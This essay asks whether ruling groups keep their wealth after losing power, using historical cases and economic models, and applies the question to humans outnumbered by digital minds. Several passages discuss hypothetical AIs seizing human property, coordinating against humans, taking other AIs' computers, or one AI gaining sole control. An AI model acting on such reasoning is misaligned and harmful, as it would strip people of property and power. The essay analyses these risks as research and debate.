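# What happened to the wealth of ruling groups that lost power, and what it suggests for humans among digital minds

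## The question of what happens to a group's wealth after it loses power

A ruling group that loses political power sometimes loses its property too, but not always. White South Africans, about 13% of the population, lost their near-monopoly of the vote in 1994 but kept most of what they owned. Two decades later they held 72% of the farmland owned by individuals, according to a government land audit reported in Farmer's Weekly. The audit's racial split covers only rural land registered to individuals, not all private land, as Daily Maverick (2025) pointed out. French settlers in Algeria fared much worse, even though the Évian Accords of March 1962, which opened the way to independence, promised that nobody's property would be taken without fair compensation fixed in advance. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1922/2009* (2013) records former settlers' accounts of seizures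 from July 1962, the month of independence, and of an October 1963 decree that nationalized French farms.

The same question now comes up in writing about AI, where the group that might lose power while still owning most things is humanity.

### Power and wealth

Wealth is what people own, including land, houses, shares, savings and pension rights, minus what they owe. Power is the ability to set the rules that others live under, or to stop someone else from setting them. It can be de jure, which comes from legal rules such as the right to vote or to sit in parliament, or de facto, which comes from money, arms, organization or being needed, regardless of the law. A group can lose one and keep the other. For example, a landowner whose tenants have just gained the vote has less de jure power than before, but he may still be the only employer in the district and own its newspaper.

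Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, built a mathematical model on the difference between de jure and de facto power. When a change of political institutions in the model shifts de jure power away from an elite, the elite has a reason to invest more in de facto power. This investment can partly or completely offset the loss. One possible outcome is what they call captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic institutions still favor the old elite.

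This makes it harder to say when a group has lost power, and it can make comparisons between cases circular. If landowners count as still powerful because they kept their land, no case can disprove the claim that power protects property. It is more useful to look for leverage, meaning anything a weakened group can still withhold or inflict that its new rulers care about, such as skills that nobody else has or an army across the border. A researcher can check for these without first knowing whether the group kept its wealth.

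### Five ways to lose wealth

The most visible way a group loses its wealth is seizure, or expropriation, in which a state or an armed group takes property and pays little or nothing for it. Legal records may not show the seizure. The Algerian claimants say that, in strict law, they still hold title to their property but have lost all use of it.

In a compulsory purchase, the state takes property by law and pays for it. The payment may be full or partial, and a full payment may later lose value. A landowner paid in cash can buy other assets immediately, while one paid in thirty-year bonds depends on the government honoring them and the currency keeping its value. Land reform, the transfer of farmland from large owners to tenants, smallholders or the state, can take either form, so the term alone doesn't show how the old owners fared.

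Taxation leaves the owner in place and takes part of the return each year. If an estate yields 4% of its value and the tax is 1% of its value, the tax takes a quarter of the income. If the tax is 6%, more than the estate yields, the owner has to sell part of the estate every year to pay it, which could reasonably be called either taxation or slow expropriation.

Inflation reduces the real value of nominal claims, which are rights to a fixed sum of money, such as bonds, mortgages, bank deposits and rents fixed by a long lease. If prices rise 10% a year, a fixed sum buys 39% as much after ten years. By then, someone who lent money against a field has lost most of the loan's real value to the borrower, who still owns the field.

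The last way is dilution, in which a group's share of total wealth falls because other people's wealth grows faster. Nobody takes anything from the group, and it may be getting richer the whole time.

These five often work together. A government that pays for estates with fixed-sum bonds and then allows high inflation has come close to expropriating the owners, even if nobody planned it. Seizure and compulsory purchase require somebody to decide that these owners should give up their property, but inflation and dilution can ruin a group or shrink its share of wealth even when its rulers have no wish to harm it. So an explanation of why majorities refrain from seizing property could be correct, and the old owners could still end up with a negligible share of total wealth.

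### What counts as keeping it

"They kept their wealth" can mean at least three things: that the group can buy as much as before, that it holds the same share of total wealth, or that its members are still among the richest. An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 100 old families own 1 million each, and 900 other families own about 111,000 each, or 100 million in total. Nobody seizes anything, but after inflation the old families' wealth grows 2% a year and the other families' wealth grows 6%.

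| | At the start | After 10 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of an old family | 1.00 million | 1.22 million | 3.28 million |
| Wealth of another family | 0.11 million | 0.20 million | 3.67 million |
| Old families' share of all wealth | 50% | 40.5% | 9% |
| Old families' rank | top tenth | top tenth | bottom tenth |

After ten years, the old families are richer than before and six times as rich as their neighbors, so an observer would report that they had done well. After sixty years, or roughly two generations, their purchasing power has more than tripled, but their share has collapsed, and every other family has been richer than them since the fifty-eighth year.

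If the state instead takes three quarters of each old family's wealth on the first day, but the family puts the remainder into whatever is growing at 6%, the family has 0.45 million after ten years, less than half of what it began with. After sixty years it has about 8.2 million, two and a half times as much as a family that had nothing taken. A growth gap of four points lasting sixty years is a lot to assume, and real families also spend, divide their estates and invest badly. But the example shows that the amount taken doesn't by itself determine the eventual loss, and that ten years can be too soon to see that loss.

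Data from South Africa show a milder version of the same divergence. *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Czajka and Gethin, 2025) combines surveys, tax records and national accounts from 1993 to 2019. Average white income per person before taxes and transfers, in dollars of constant purchasing power, rose from $45,000 in 1993 to $75,000 in 2007, then fell to $62,000 in 2019. The average white person owned 35 to 38 times as much as the average Black person in 1993 and 12 to 16 times as much in 2019 (the working paper contains two slightly different sets of estimates). Practically everyone in the top 1% of incomes was white until the early 1990s, but by 2019 Black South Africans made up 24% of that group. White South Africans could therefore buy more on average in 2019 than in 1993, and their lead over others shrank but remained very large.

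In any case of this kind, averages can hide differences within the group, and the group's share of income depends on its size. The rise in white incomes in South Africa went mostly to the richer half, while the poorer half's incomes nearly stagnated. White people fell from 13% of the population to 7%, and their share of national income before taxes shrank almost as fast. Although the group's share fell a lot, its average member lost nothing. The South African record is also still short, since two generations from 1994 will not have passed until the 2050s.

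The right measure of wealth depends on what the wealth is for. Purchasing power is what matters to someone who wants food, medicine and a comfortable house, but buying political influence or things in fixed supply, such as land in a good location, depends on how much one has relative to other bidders.

### Why the question comes up about AI

Digital minds are AI systems or brain emulations (software reproductions of particular human brains) that could have interests of their own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that because software is easy to copy, their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in centuries. Once a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, somebody has a reason to make another. If copying continues until a mind's wage only just covers the cost of running it, wages may fall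 below what a human needs to stay alive. Humans could then no longer live by working and would need transfer payments or property.

A universal basic income, paid out of taxes, is the usual proposal for people whom AI puts out of work. Shulman and Bostrom ask what happens if digital minds have at least as good a claim to it. If a treasury could pay 10 billion humans $20,000 a year each, adding 990 billion digital minds would cut the equal stipend to $200. Paying by need or benefit would not protect the humans' income either, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

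Digital minds that reproduce this fast would soon be an enormous supermajority, and ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to govern. They would then control transfer payments and the system of property rights, so both of the incomes left to humans would depend on what the digital voters decided.

The argument concerns what democratic principles imply and does not forecast that anyone will give software the vote. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss ways around the conclusion. They note that people who could duplicate themselves at will would presumably face limits on using copies to swing elections, perhaps by having to share one vote with their copies. Similar limits on digital minds might then be fair. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) states more bluntly that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society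 must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. Such rules deal only with de jure power, though. Digital minds that did nearly all the work and ran the machines, including the weapons, would have a great deal of de facto power even without votes. The historical cases are most relevant to a digital majority in the full sense, meaning digital minds that outnumber humans and also hold most of the power.

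Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to the digital minds that get the most well-being out of each unit of resources, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, the third might be at least 90% as good as the first, because the economy would be so much larger. Humans could give up nearly all of their share and still gain a great deal of purchasing power. Three years later, they tentatively proposed about 10% of natural resources and wealth for existing humanity. They think the hard part is making any such division last once humans are the weaker party. One remedy they consider is creating digital minds that want to uphold the division and will design their successors to want the same, but this raises an ethical problem about engineering someone's consent.

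The speed of digital minds makes this harder. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep their historical frequency but run at digital speed, one human lifetime would contain an implausibly large number of them. If a country has one mass expropriation every 150 years and its history runs a hundred times faster, a person who lives to 80 would go through about 53. This inference depends on upheavals speeding up along with thought, and some parts of them, such as building things and moving armies, might not speed up nearly as much. Still, a protection that has held for two human generations may not have been tested for long by the standards of a digital society.

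Humans in this scenario would be rentiers, people who live on rent, interest or dividends rather than work. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson likens them to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their property. Later writers disagree about how the rentiers would do even if their property is respected. According to Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, once AI lets capital fully replace human work, the people who are richest at that moment, or their heirs, will eventually own nearly everything unless governments tax capital heavily. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, instead expects humanity as a whole to live in abundance while its share of wealth shrinks towards zero. They disagree mainly about how much of the new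 wealth would go to existing owners and how much to newcomers, including AIs that come to own property.

Much of this debate draws on historical comparisons. Beren's main example is the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026), covers the British settlers in Tasmania and the possibility that AIs would take only part of humans' property.

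### Three views and four questions

There are three main views of what protects a weakened group's wealth. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that seizing one group's property frightens all other owners, so a majority that owns property has good reason to leave the group alone. A second view is that owners keep their property only while they have some leverage over the new rulers. Beren holds the third view, that old wealth can escape seizure and still stop mattering because newer wealth outgrows it.

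These views can be tested against the aristocrats, settlers, landlords and savers who lost power or property in the past by asking the same four questions about each case. Who gained power? What leverage did the old group still have? In which of the five ways did it lose property, if it lost any? What did it have left after ten years, and after two generations?

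## The view that seizing one group's property frightens all other owners

Retired people do little of a society's work and could not defend their savings by force, but working people rarely rob them. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) argues from this that humans could reasonably hope to keep their property among far more capable minds. In the robot economy he imagines, output doubles about every month, and humans live off shares, patents and real estate whose value grows about as fast. Humans without assets, insurance or charity could starve. If the workers are brain emulations, older emulations would retire too, and they would be allies to humans because they would have as much to fear from wars and revolutions.

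In his 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributed the retirees' safety to law. He argued that humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. He was disagreeing with most of the two dozen experts at a workshop, who thought it very important to give robots the right values. He conceded that if enough newcomers joined a democracy, they might vote to overturn the law under which the earlier residents prosper.

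Retirees have other protections, though, because workers love their own parents and expect to grow old themselves. Assadi told Filan that he didn't want to rely much on the comparison, since people have special norms about the old. His own argument is meant not to depend on affection.

### Alaska and the fear of being next

Assadi treats property as the solution to a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Drivers, for example, can use either side of the road as long as they all use the same one. When several arrangements could work, people tend to settle on a focal point, the one they expect everyone else to choose. Existing ownership is one such focal point. It saves people from searching for an empty house every night, and it gives restaurant owners a reason to clean the floors, since they expect to keep the profits.

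Alaska's property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win the war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks that fellow feeling is part of what stops them, but that the main reason is the effect on other owners, who would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose what they build also stop building, so even owners who kept their property would find less to buy.

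Assadi offers this as a thought experiment, not as evidence. Filan also objected that he and an Alaskan are in much the same position, while humans who produce nothing are in a different position from AIs that do all the work.

Assadi concludes that large societies protect property because it is useful to them, not because humans instinctively respect it. Hunter-gatherers live in the conditions closest to those in which humans evolved, yet they have the weakest property rights. They use ridicule and ostracism to press successful hunters to share their kills, and sometimes murder those who refuse. AIs might not share a human instinct for respecting property, but he also concludes that AIs which trade and invest would find protecting it useful too. They would need to own something first, so he wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and hold land, shares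 and bonds.

Suppose there are three kinds of AI, which Assadi calls A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. Humans no longer do any useful work, but the A AIs still do. If the other AIs propose to take the humans' property, the A AIs can foresee that better models will one day make them useless too. They will then be in the humans' position, with savings but no useful work to do. The B AIs can reason the same way about the C AIs, and the C AIs about their successors. Each kind therefore has a reason to protect obsolete owners, even if it doesn't like them or need anything from them.

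### War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalizing industry without compensation, requisitioning food from peasants and suppressing private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, urban wages by about two-thirds, and the population of Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg by almost 60%.

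These figures hold up fairly well. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) estimated Russia's national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. By 1921 large-scale industry was producing 84% less than in 1913, and industry as a whole about three-quarters less. Total farm output had fallen by 55%, which is worse than Assadi's harvest figure. But they note in their data appendix that their farm estimates for these years are well below other scholars', probably because of how they corrected the poor grain statistics.

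Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, report that money wages fell to 4% of their prewar value after inflation. Total pay fell by less because factories had begun paying workers in goods. Smith (2020), in *flight from the cities*, quotes population counts from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin in which Moscow shrank by 49% and Petrograd by 69% between 1917 and 1920, or 60% for the two together. *Depopulation of the Cities*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, reports that the number of industrial workers in Petrograd fell from 406,000 to 123,000 over about the same period.

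It is harder to say how much of this was due to confiscation. Russia had been at war since 1914, and by 1917 national income was already 18% below its 1913 level. A civil war followed. The table shows Harrison and Markevich's figures for output as a percentage of its 1913 level.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 54 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 22 |
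| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 | 54 |
| All national income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 | 44 |

The timing suggests that the fighting was not the main cause of the fall in large-scale industrial output. Half of that fall came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies. The Bolsheviks nationalized the most important large firms that June, and large-scale output fell 57% over the year. Output from small-scale industry, which they left in private hands for longer, fell 6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nationalization, because large factories had been supplying the war against Germany, which ended for Russia in March 1918, and transport collapsed in the same year.

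Evidence from farming helps to separate the two causes. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by 20% in provinces where there was fighting and by 12% where there was none. In the central black-earth region, rye yields fell by more than 30% where there was fighting and by more than 20% where there was none. The declines in places without fighting were therefore more than half as large as those in places with it. But the war also brought inflation, conscription and a shortage of manufactured goods to the quiet provinces, which may explain some of their decline.

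Output also failed to recover when the fighting died down. It began to recover only in 1922, after the government had restored private trade, although bad weather in 1921 contributed to the delay. Harrison and Markevich think the Bolsheviks' confrontational policies, including widespread confiscation, were probably the first cause of the disruption, but they add that there is still no definitive study of the subject.

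This is good evidence that general confiscation ruins an economy, but weaker evidence that seizing one group's property frightens other owners, because the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone. Whatever peasants thought about the landlords' fate, they had reason to sow less because the state was taking their surplus grain and there was little to buy in return. A better test would be a case where a government seized only one group's property.

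The order of the seizures does fit Assadi's warning. After the revolution, peasant communities took the aristocrats' estates, and often the land of neighbors who had left the commune to farm separately. By the summer of 1918 the government was requisitioning the peasants' grain. People who had gained from the first seizures lost property in the later ones, but the risk of this had not stopped them from taking the land.

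### How much fear it takes

The amount of fear needed to deter a seizure depends on how much there is to take. Suppose humans own 5 units of wealth out of 100 and AIs own the other 95. If the AIs took everything the humans have, their wealth would grow by 5/95, or about 5.3%. The seizure would make them richer unless it cost them more than 5.3% of their original wealth through lost investment, disrupted trade and damage from human resistance. If humans own a share *s* of all wealth, the break-even cost is *s*/(1 − *s*) of the AIs' original wealth.

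Fear alone could impose a cost of this size. Suppose an AI values an asset by its future income, discounted at 5% a year. If it comes to believe it has an extra chance *p* of losing the asset each year, the asset's value to it falls by a fraction *p*/(5% + *p*). The last column of the table shows how rare the feared expropriations could be and still cancel the gain.

| Humans' share of all wealth | Cost at which seizure stops paying | Expropriations the AIs would have to fear |
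|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% of the AIs' wealth | one in 60 years |
| 5% | 5.3% | one in 360 years |
| 1% | 1.0% | one in about 2,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | one in about 20,000 years |

On these assumptions, humans become safer as their share of wealth shrinks, because there is less to gain from robbing them and even slight fear among other owners is enough to outweigh that gain. But a smaller seizure might also cause less fear. Seizing a fifth of the world's wealth would alarm most owners, but seizing a thousandth might not, especially if the victims were very unlike them. If fear falls in proportion to the amount taken, humans with 0.1% of the wealth are about as exposed as humans with 5%.

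The calculation also treats the AIs as a single party. A faction that owned 10 units could seize all 5 human units for itself. If the resulting fear cost every AI 6% of its wealth, the AIs together would lose 5.7 units, but the faction would lose only 0.6 and gain 4.4 overall. The other AIs would have to stop it, and Assadi suggests they might police one another for this reason. Filan worries that each AI might have perhaps a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, and that the first success would start a chain reaction by giving the others less reason to hold back. If 200 factions each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi found this possibility somewhat concerning.

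### Cutting out the useless

Filan's biggest objection is that AIs could seize property only from owners who do no useful work. An AI that still earned a wage would then have no reason to fear losing its own property, and production would continue as before.

Assadi replies that an AI that works now will eventually be idle and have savings. A rule that those who don't work shall not eat is bad for anyone who plans to retire and for any AI that a newer model will replace. This argument holds only if AI progress continues long enough for every model to expect a better successor. Filan thinks progress might eventually stop, leaving some AIs that will never become obsolete.

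Assadi answered that even the best AIs might depend on weaker ones. Filan imagined a workforce made up of 60% the best AIs and 40% lesser AIs. After a seizure of human property, the lesser AIs might refuse to work for the same wages, which Assadi called a general strike. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could then take the lesser AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them, an option that human conquerors have never had. Assadi thought that the lesser AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap models would probably remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs. They did not settle how hard it would be to protect the computers.

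The reply to Filan also assumes that AIs will see the treatment of weaker minds as a precedent for how they will be treated themselves. Humans who expect AI to surpass them could already apply this reasoning to farm animals, but few do. As far as Filan knows, most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi answered that animals don't follow any norm against killing, and that most people have never thought about the parallel, while AIs will all know that successors are coming. These differences are real, but the people most aware of the argument mostly haven't acted on it, which is some evidence against Assadi's view.

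Taxation could have much the same result as seizure without singling out one group. If AI voters taxed all wealth at a rate higher than its return, a working AI could pay the tax out of its wages, but a human living off investments would have to keep selling them until little was left. Other owners would have no reason to fear being next, because they would already be paying the same rate. An AI that expected to live on its savings would have a reason to vote against the tax, but one that expected to keep working might not.

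### When the argument fails

Assadi names three alternatives to the existing system of property. His argument fails if AIs would gain more than they would lose by switching to one of them.

Alternatively, a single AI could own everything. An AI that could defeat everyone else and run an economy alone would have no use for other owners' confidence. Assadi thinks this would most likely come about through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. Progress accelerates in this way if software efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that this has been happening in recent years. But he expects an explosion to run short of chips and outside data, and in an essay last edited in January 2026 he gave an explosion a 5–10% chance. He also told Filan that he would put the risk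 of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. All of these estimates are rough personal guesses.

A second possibility is that AIs coordinate well enough to act as one and divide the gains without relying on property. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties hide information from each other and find it hard to believe a promise if its maker will later be strong enough to break it. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them could secretly give it a back door.

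Assadi thinks humans can still be safe if AIs are merely much better than humans at coordinating. Amazon, for example, uses corporate structures that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his stock. In his view, this safety depends on both sides beginning within the same system of property, so he has much more hope for humans if AIs develop gradually and join existing institutions than if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly.

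The remaining alternative is a rule that lets every AI keep its property, however obsolete the AI becomes, but lets no human keep theirs. This rule would remove the fear that protects humans in the example of the A, B and C AIs, so Assadi's reply to Filan depends on AIs not settling on it. He argues that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that AIs of many kinds, working in organizations alongside humans, would have little reason to form a single camp. Denying AIs rights could give them a reason to do so. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the death of all the French there. But even if AIs had rights, they might find it easy to distinguish themselves from humans. Filan noted that access to one another's training records could help AIs tell how alike they are, and humans have no such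 records.

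## The view that property lasts only while its owners keep some leverage

If AIs could take humans' property without frightening one another, humans would need some other protection, and leverage might provide it. Owners may keep their property because they could respond to a seizure by striking, leaving, fighting or withholding something, which would leave the new rulers worse off than if they had taken nothing. On this view, a treaty or constitution protects property only as far as the owners can punish whoever breaks it.

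### Promises made under a passing threat

The theory starts from the commitment problem, the difficulty of believing a promise that its maker will later be strong enough to break. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used it to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that is usually too disorganized to revolt. Each year there is a chance *q* that the poor could overthrow the elite. When they can, the elite can offer to tax itself and give them the money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. If *q* is one in ten, a promise to pay 10 every year is worth about 1 a year.

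When *q* is low enough, nothing the elite can pay the poor today is worth as much to them as a revolution. The elite can then prevent one only by extending the vote, which means giving up control of taxation. When *q* is high, the poor can believe the elite's promise to keep paying, because the threat of revolution will soon return, and the elite stays in power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

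An elite that has given up power faces the same problem itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) points out that reformers may offer to compensate an elite for stepping aside peacefully, but have no incentive to pay once it has done so.

Former rulers are in a weaker position than the poor in the model. If the elite skips a payment to the poor when they pose no threat, it will start paying again when the threat returns. But former rulers who lose an estate in a year when they have no leverage may never get it back, so they need leverage every year. If there is a 2% chance each year that their leverage lapses, and the majority seizes the property the first time it does, they have an 82% chance of still holding the property after ten years but only a 30% chance after sixty.

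Owners who foresee this may act before power shifts. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements* considers an ethnic minority that negotiates with a majority before an election. If the minority fears that the majority will drop the agreement as soon as it controls the state's means of coercion, the minority may start a civil war or try to secede, even though war is costly.

### When a promise holds and when it breaks

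Suppose a majority would gain 100 by seizing a minority's property, but the owners could inflict a loss of 150 through strikes, capital flight or revolt. Seizure would leave the majority 50 worse off, so it keeps its promise to respect the property. Twenty years later, the majority has its own engineers and army, and the owners can inflict a loss of only 60. Seizure would now leave the majority 40 better off, so it breaks its promise, even though it is no greedier than before and the wording of the promise hasn't changed.

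The majority also has to believe the threat. A strike or revolt hurts the owners too, and by the time they carry it out, the property may already be gone. If the majority thinks the owners are only 50% likely to follow through, the expected cost of seizure falls from 150 to 75, and seizure becomes worthwhile. To deter seizure, the majority must think the owners are more than two-thirds likely to follow through. A threat to move money abroad is easier to believe, since the owner benefits from doing it.

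Rulers can also ignore leverage or misjudge it. Russia's peasants controlled the food supply, which is about as much leverage as a group can have, but the Bolsheviks requisitioned their grain anyway. The peasants probably helped to end the policy by sowing less, but their leverage hadn't prevented it.

Owners whose leverage has fallen can still keep some of their property. Suppose they own 100 and can make seizing it cost the majority 60. The majority would gain 40 by taking everything, so the owners could give it 40 instead. Taking the remaining 60 would then cost the majority as much as it was worth. But this works only if the owners' leverage comes from something other than the property, such as military training. If it comes from the property itself, and they can always impose a cost equal to 60% of what they own, giving up 40 reduces their leverage to 36. They then have to give up another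 24, and so on until almost nothing remains.

The same calculation can include the fear that Assadi relies on. If seizing the property frightened other owners so much that the majority would lose more than 40 as a result, the majority would hold back even if the victims could impose a loss of only 60. Leverage is therefore essential only if the majority can keep that fear small.

### How old elites buy back power

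A group that has lost the vote, or been outvoted, may be able to rebuild its leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson modeled this in 2008, distinguishing de jure from de facto power. Their model has a small elite and a much larger number of citizens, and the following quantities determine which side is stronger.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | number of people in the elite |
| *φ* | power the elite gets for each unit of money it spends on politics |
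| *ω* | citizens' power from organizing, which varies unpredictably |
| *η* | extra power citizens get from living in a democracy |

The elite's power is *φ* times its total political spending, which can go on lobbying, bribes or armed gangs. The citizens' power is *ω* + *η* in a democracy and *ω* otherwise. Each period begins under one of the two regimes. Members of the elite decide how much to spend before chance determines how well the citizens organize. The stronger side then chooses this period's economic rules and the next period's political regime, and everyone receives their income under those economic rules.

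Citizens could also spend money on politics, but in the model they don't, because each has too little at stake. Suppose 100 landowners employ 10,000 workers, each of whom produces 10. In a competitive labor market, the workers earn everything they produce. If the landowners control the rules, they can hold wages down. Output falls by 10%, and the landowners take 40% of what is left. Each landowner gains 360, while each worker loses 4.6.

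Suppose democracy gives the workers 50 extra units of power, and one unit of money buys one unit of power. The landowners can cancel this advantage by spending an extra 0.5 units each, or *η*/(*φM*) in general. In the model, they do exactly this if money buys as much power in a democracy as it did before. Control is still worth the same to them and an extra unit of spending still costs the same, so they spend until their odds of winning return to their previous level. If money buys less power in a democracy, they recover only part of the loss.

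A somewhat larger democratic advantage can backfire, because it gives the elite more reason to fight democracy. But if the advantage is large enough, catching up isn't worth the effort, so the elite stops trying and democracy lasts.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept the plantation system by intimidating Black workers, taking away their votes and restricting their movement. More effective reforms came almost a hundred years later. The example fits the model well, but it is not an independent test because it inspired some of the model's assumptions.

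The model's elite has an advantage in organizing because it is small and each member has a lot to gain. Humans among digital minds would be a minority numbering in the billions, and most of them could leave the political spending to someone else. Copies of a single AI might find it much easier to act together. Humans could therefore be outnumbered and also lack the organizational advantage that small elites have had.

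### What owners have been able to withhold

Historically, weakened groups have drawn on several kinds of leverage, and each can run out for its own reasons.

| Leverage | How owners can use it | How they can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | stop work or emigrate | the majority trains its own specialists or hires foreigners |
| Control of exports or credit | cut off foreign currency or loans | the state finds other exports or lenders |
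| Armed force | revolt or stage a coup | the new rulers build a loyal army |
| Foreign allies | call for sanctions, aid cuts or troops | the ally loses interest or prefers the new rulers |
| Votes in a coalition | bring down a government | other parties can govern without them |
| Ability to leave with assets | move money and businesses abroad | the state imposes capital controls, or the asset is land |

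Skills are an unusual asset because new rulers can't easily take them. A doctor who flees without her house still has her training. Acemoglu and Robinson mention in a footnote to their 2000 paper that human capital, meaning skills and education, may be harder to expropriate than other assets.

In their model from that year, taxation is also limited because owners can move capital out of the market into untaxed production at home, where it earns less. If capital earns 10% in the market and 7% at home, a tax of more than 30% on market income drives all of it out of the market and raises nothing. Even voters who want as much redistribution as possible will therefore stop at 30%. If capital earned only 1% at home, they could go up to 90%. This option protects owners against taxes but not against a revolution, which in the same model takes everything they have.

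Wealth can itself be a form of leverage, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. *Credible Commitment Problems and Economic Power in South Africa and Zimbabwe* (2013), a student research project, argues that South Africa's settlement lasted because white people kept control of the economy, which balanced the majority's political power. In Zimbabwe, the minority lost everything and the settlement collapsed. But if keeping control of the economy is the cause, it can't also be the outcome that leverage is meant to explain. The view is easier to test with leverage that doesn't depend on the disputed property, such as a foreign ally. If the view is right, owners will lose their property when that leverage runs out, which may be long after they lose political office.

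### Governments that no longer need people

Humans could lose most of these kinds of leverage without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Payments for labor have made up about 60% of US output for more than a century. A government that depends on skilled workers and a willing army has reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If AIs do the work, generate the tax revenue and run the security forces, that reason disappears. Strikes do little harm when AIs can fill the jobs, and automated weapons might fire on a crowd even where soldiers might have refused.

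Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments live on outside income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison may understate the change, because oil-rich governments still need human soldiers and officials and spend some of the money on keeping them loyal, which an automated state would have less need to do.

Redistribution might not restore the balance either. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have something to live on, but the state no longer depends on them for money, and they depend on it instead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the state leverage over its citizens.

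This argument explains why a state might stop looking after people, but the state would need a further motive to rob them. Humans who owned land, energy supplies or shares in AI companies would have something worth taking. Those who lived on government payments would have little to seize, but the state could stop paying them.

Ownership of AI might be a new source of leverage for some people. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces human labor will weaken society's incentive to care about humans while entrenching those who already have power. It counts factories and data centers as capital, as well as money. Someone who could switch off a data center would have a lot of leverage, but a shareholder whose instructions the AIs could ignore would not. In a digital majority, AIs hold most of the power, so most human owners would presumably be like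 that shareholder.

### Rich, idle and outnumbered

In early 2026, two writers criticized economic essays, including Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, for taking property rights for granted. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, observes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a corporation. The right has value because the state has the force, the information and the will to uphold it. An economist who assumes property will be secure is therefore making an assumption about who will govern. Property may still turn out to be secure, but a forecast of who will own the future needs a theory of politics.

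The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Dos Capital*. He expects that if AIs could own property, they would end up with nearly all the capital even if they respected what humans owned. If humans weren't losing their share fast enough, he thinks the AIs might coordinate to take it while still respecting one another's property, which is the selective seizure that Assadi considers unlikely. Mowshowitz says this has commonly happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power, though he names no cases.

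He also does not think humans could rely on moving their wealth elsewhere. He notes that the main powers could enforce a global wealth tax if they wanted to, and that voters would probably not be among those powers once they had no economic or military importance. The threat of capital flight works only if owners have somewhere to move their wealth, so if AIs governed every country, humans would need some of those AI governments to compete for it.

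Property might also survive because of how people design AIs. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, another essay that argues against assuming property rights will last, thinks AIs may continue to follow their specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. If the specification required respect for human property, an AI that reliably followed it would respect that property even if humans had no leverage. The calculation of 100 against 60 assumes that rulers care only about what they gain and lose, and AIs might not. But this protection requires someone to write it into the specification, and it has to survive when AIs design their successors.

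The economist Bryan Caplan also thinks the outcome depends on what the AIs are like. In a June 2016 post on Econlib, he reviewed Hanson's *Age of Em*, a book about a society of brain emulations, or "ems". He expected humans to stay in charge and keep their property if AIs had robot-like minds, but thought AIs with minds like ours would "probably do terrible things" to the first humans they met. In Hanson's scenario, ems vastly outnumber humans, while humans own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Caplan thought this was likely to lead to group conflict.

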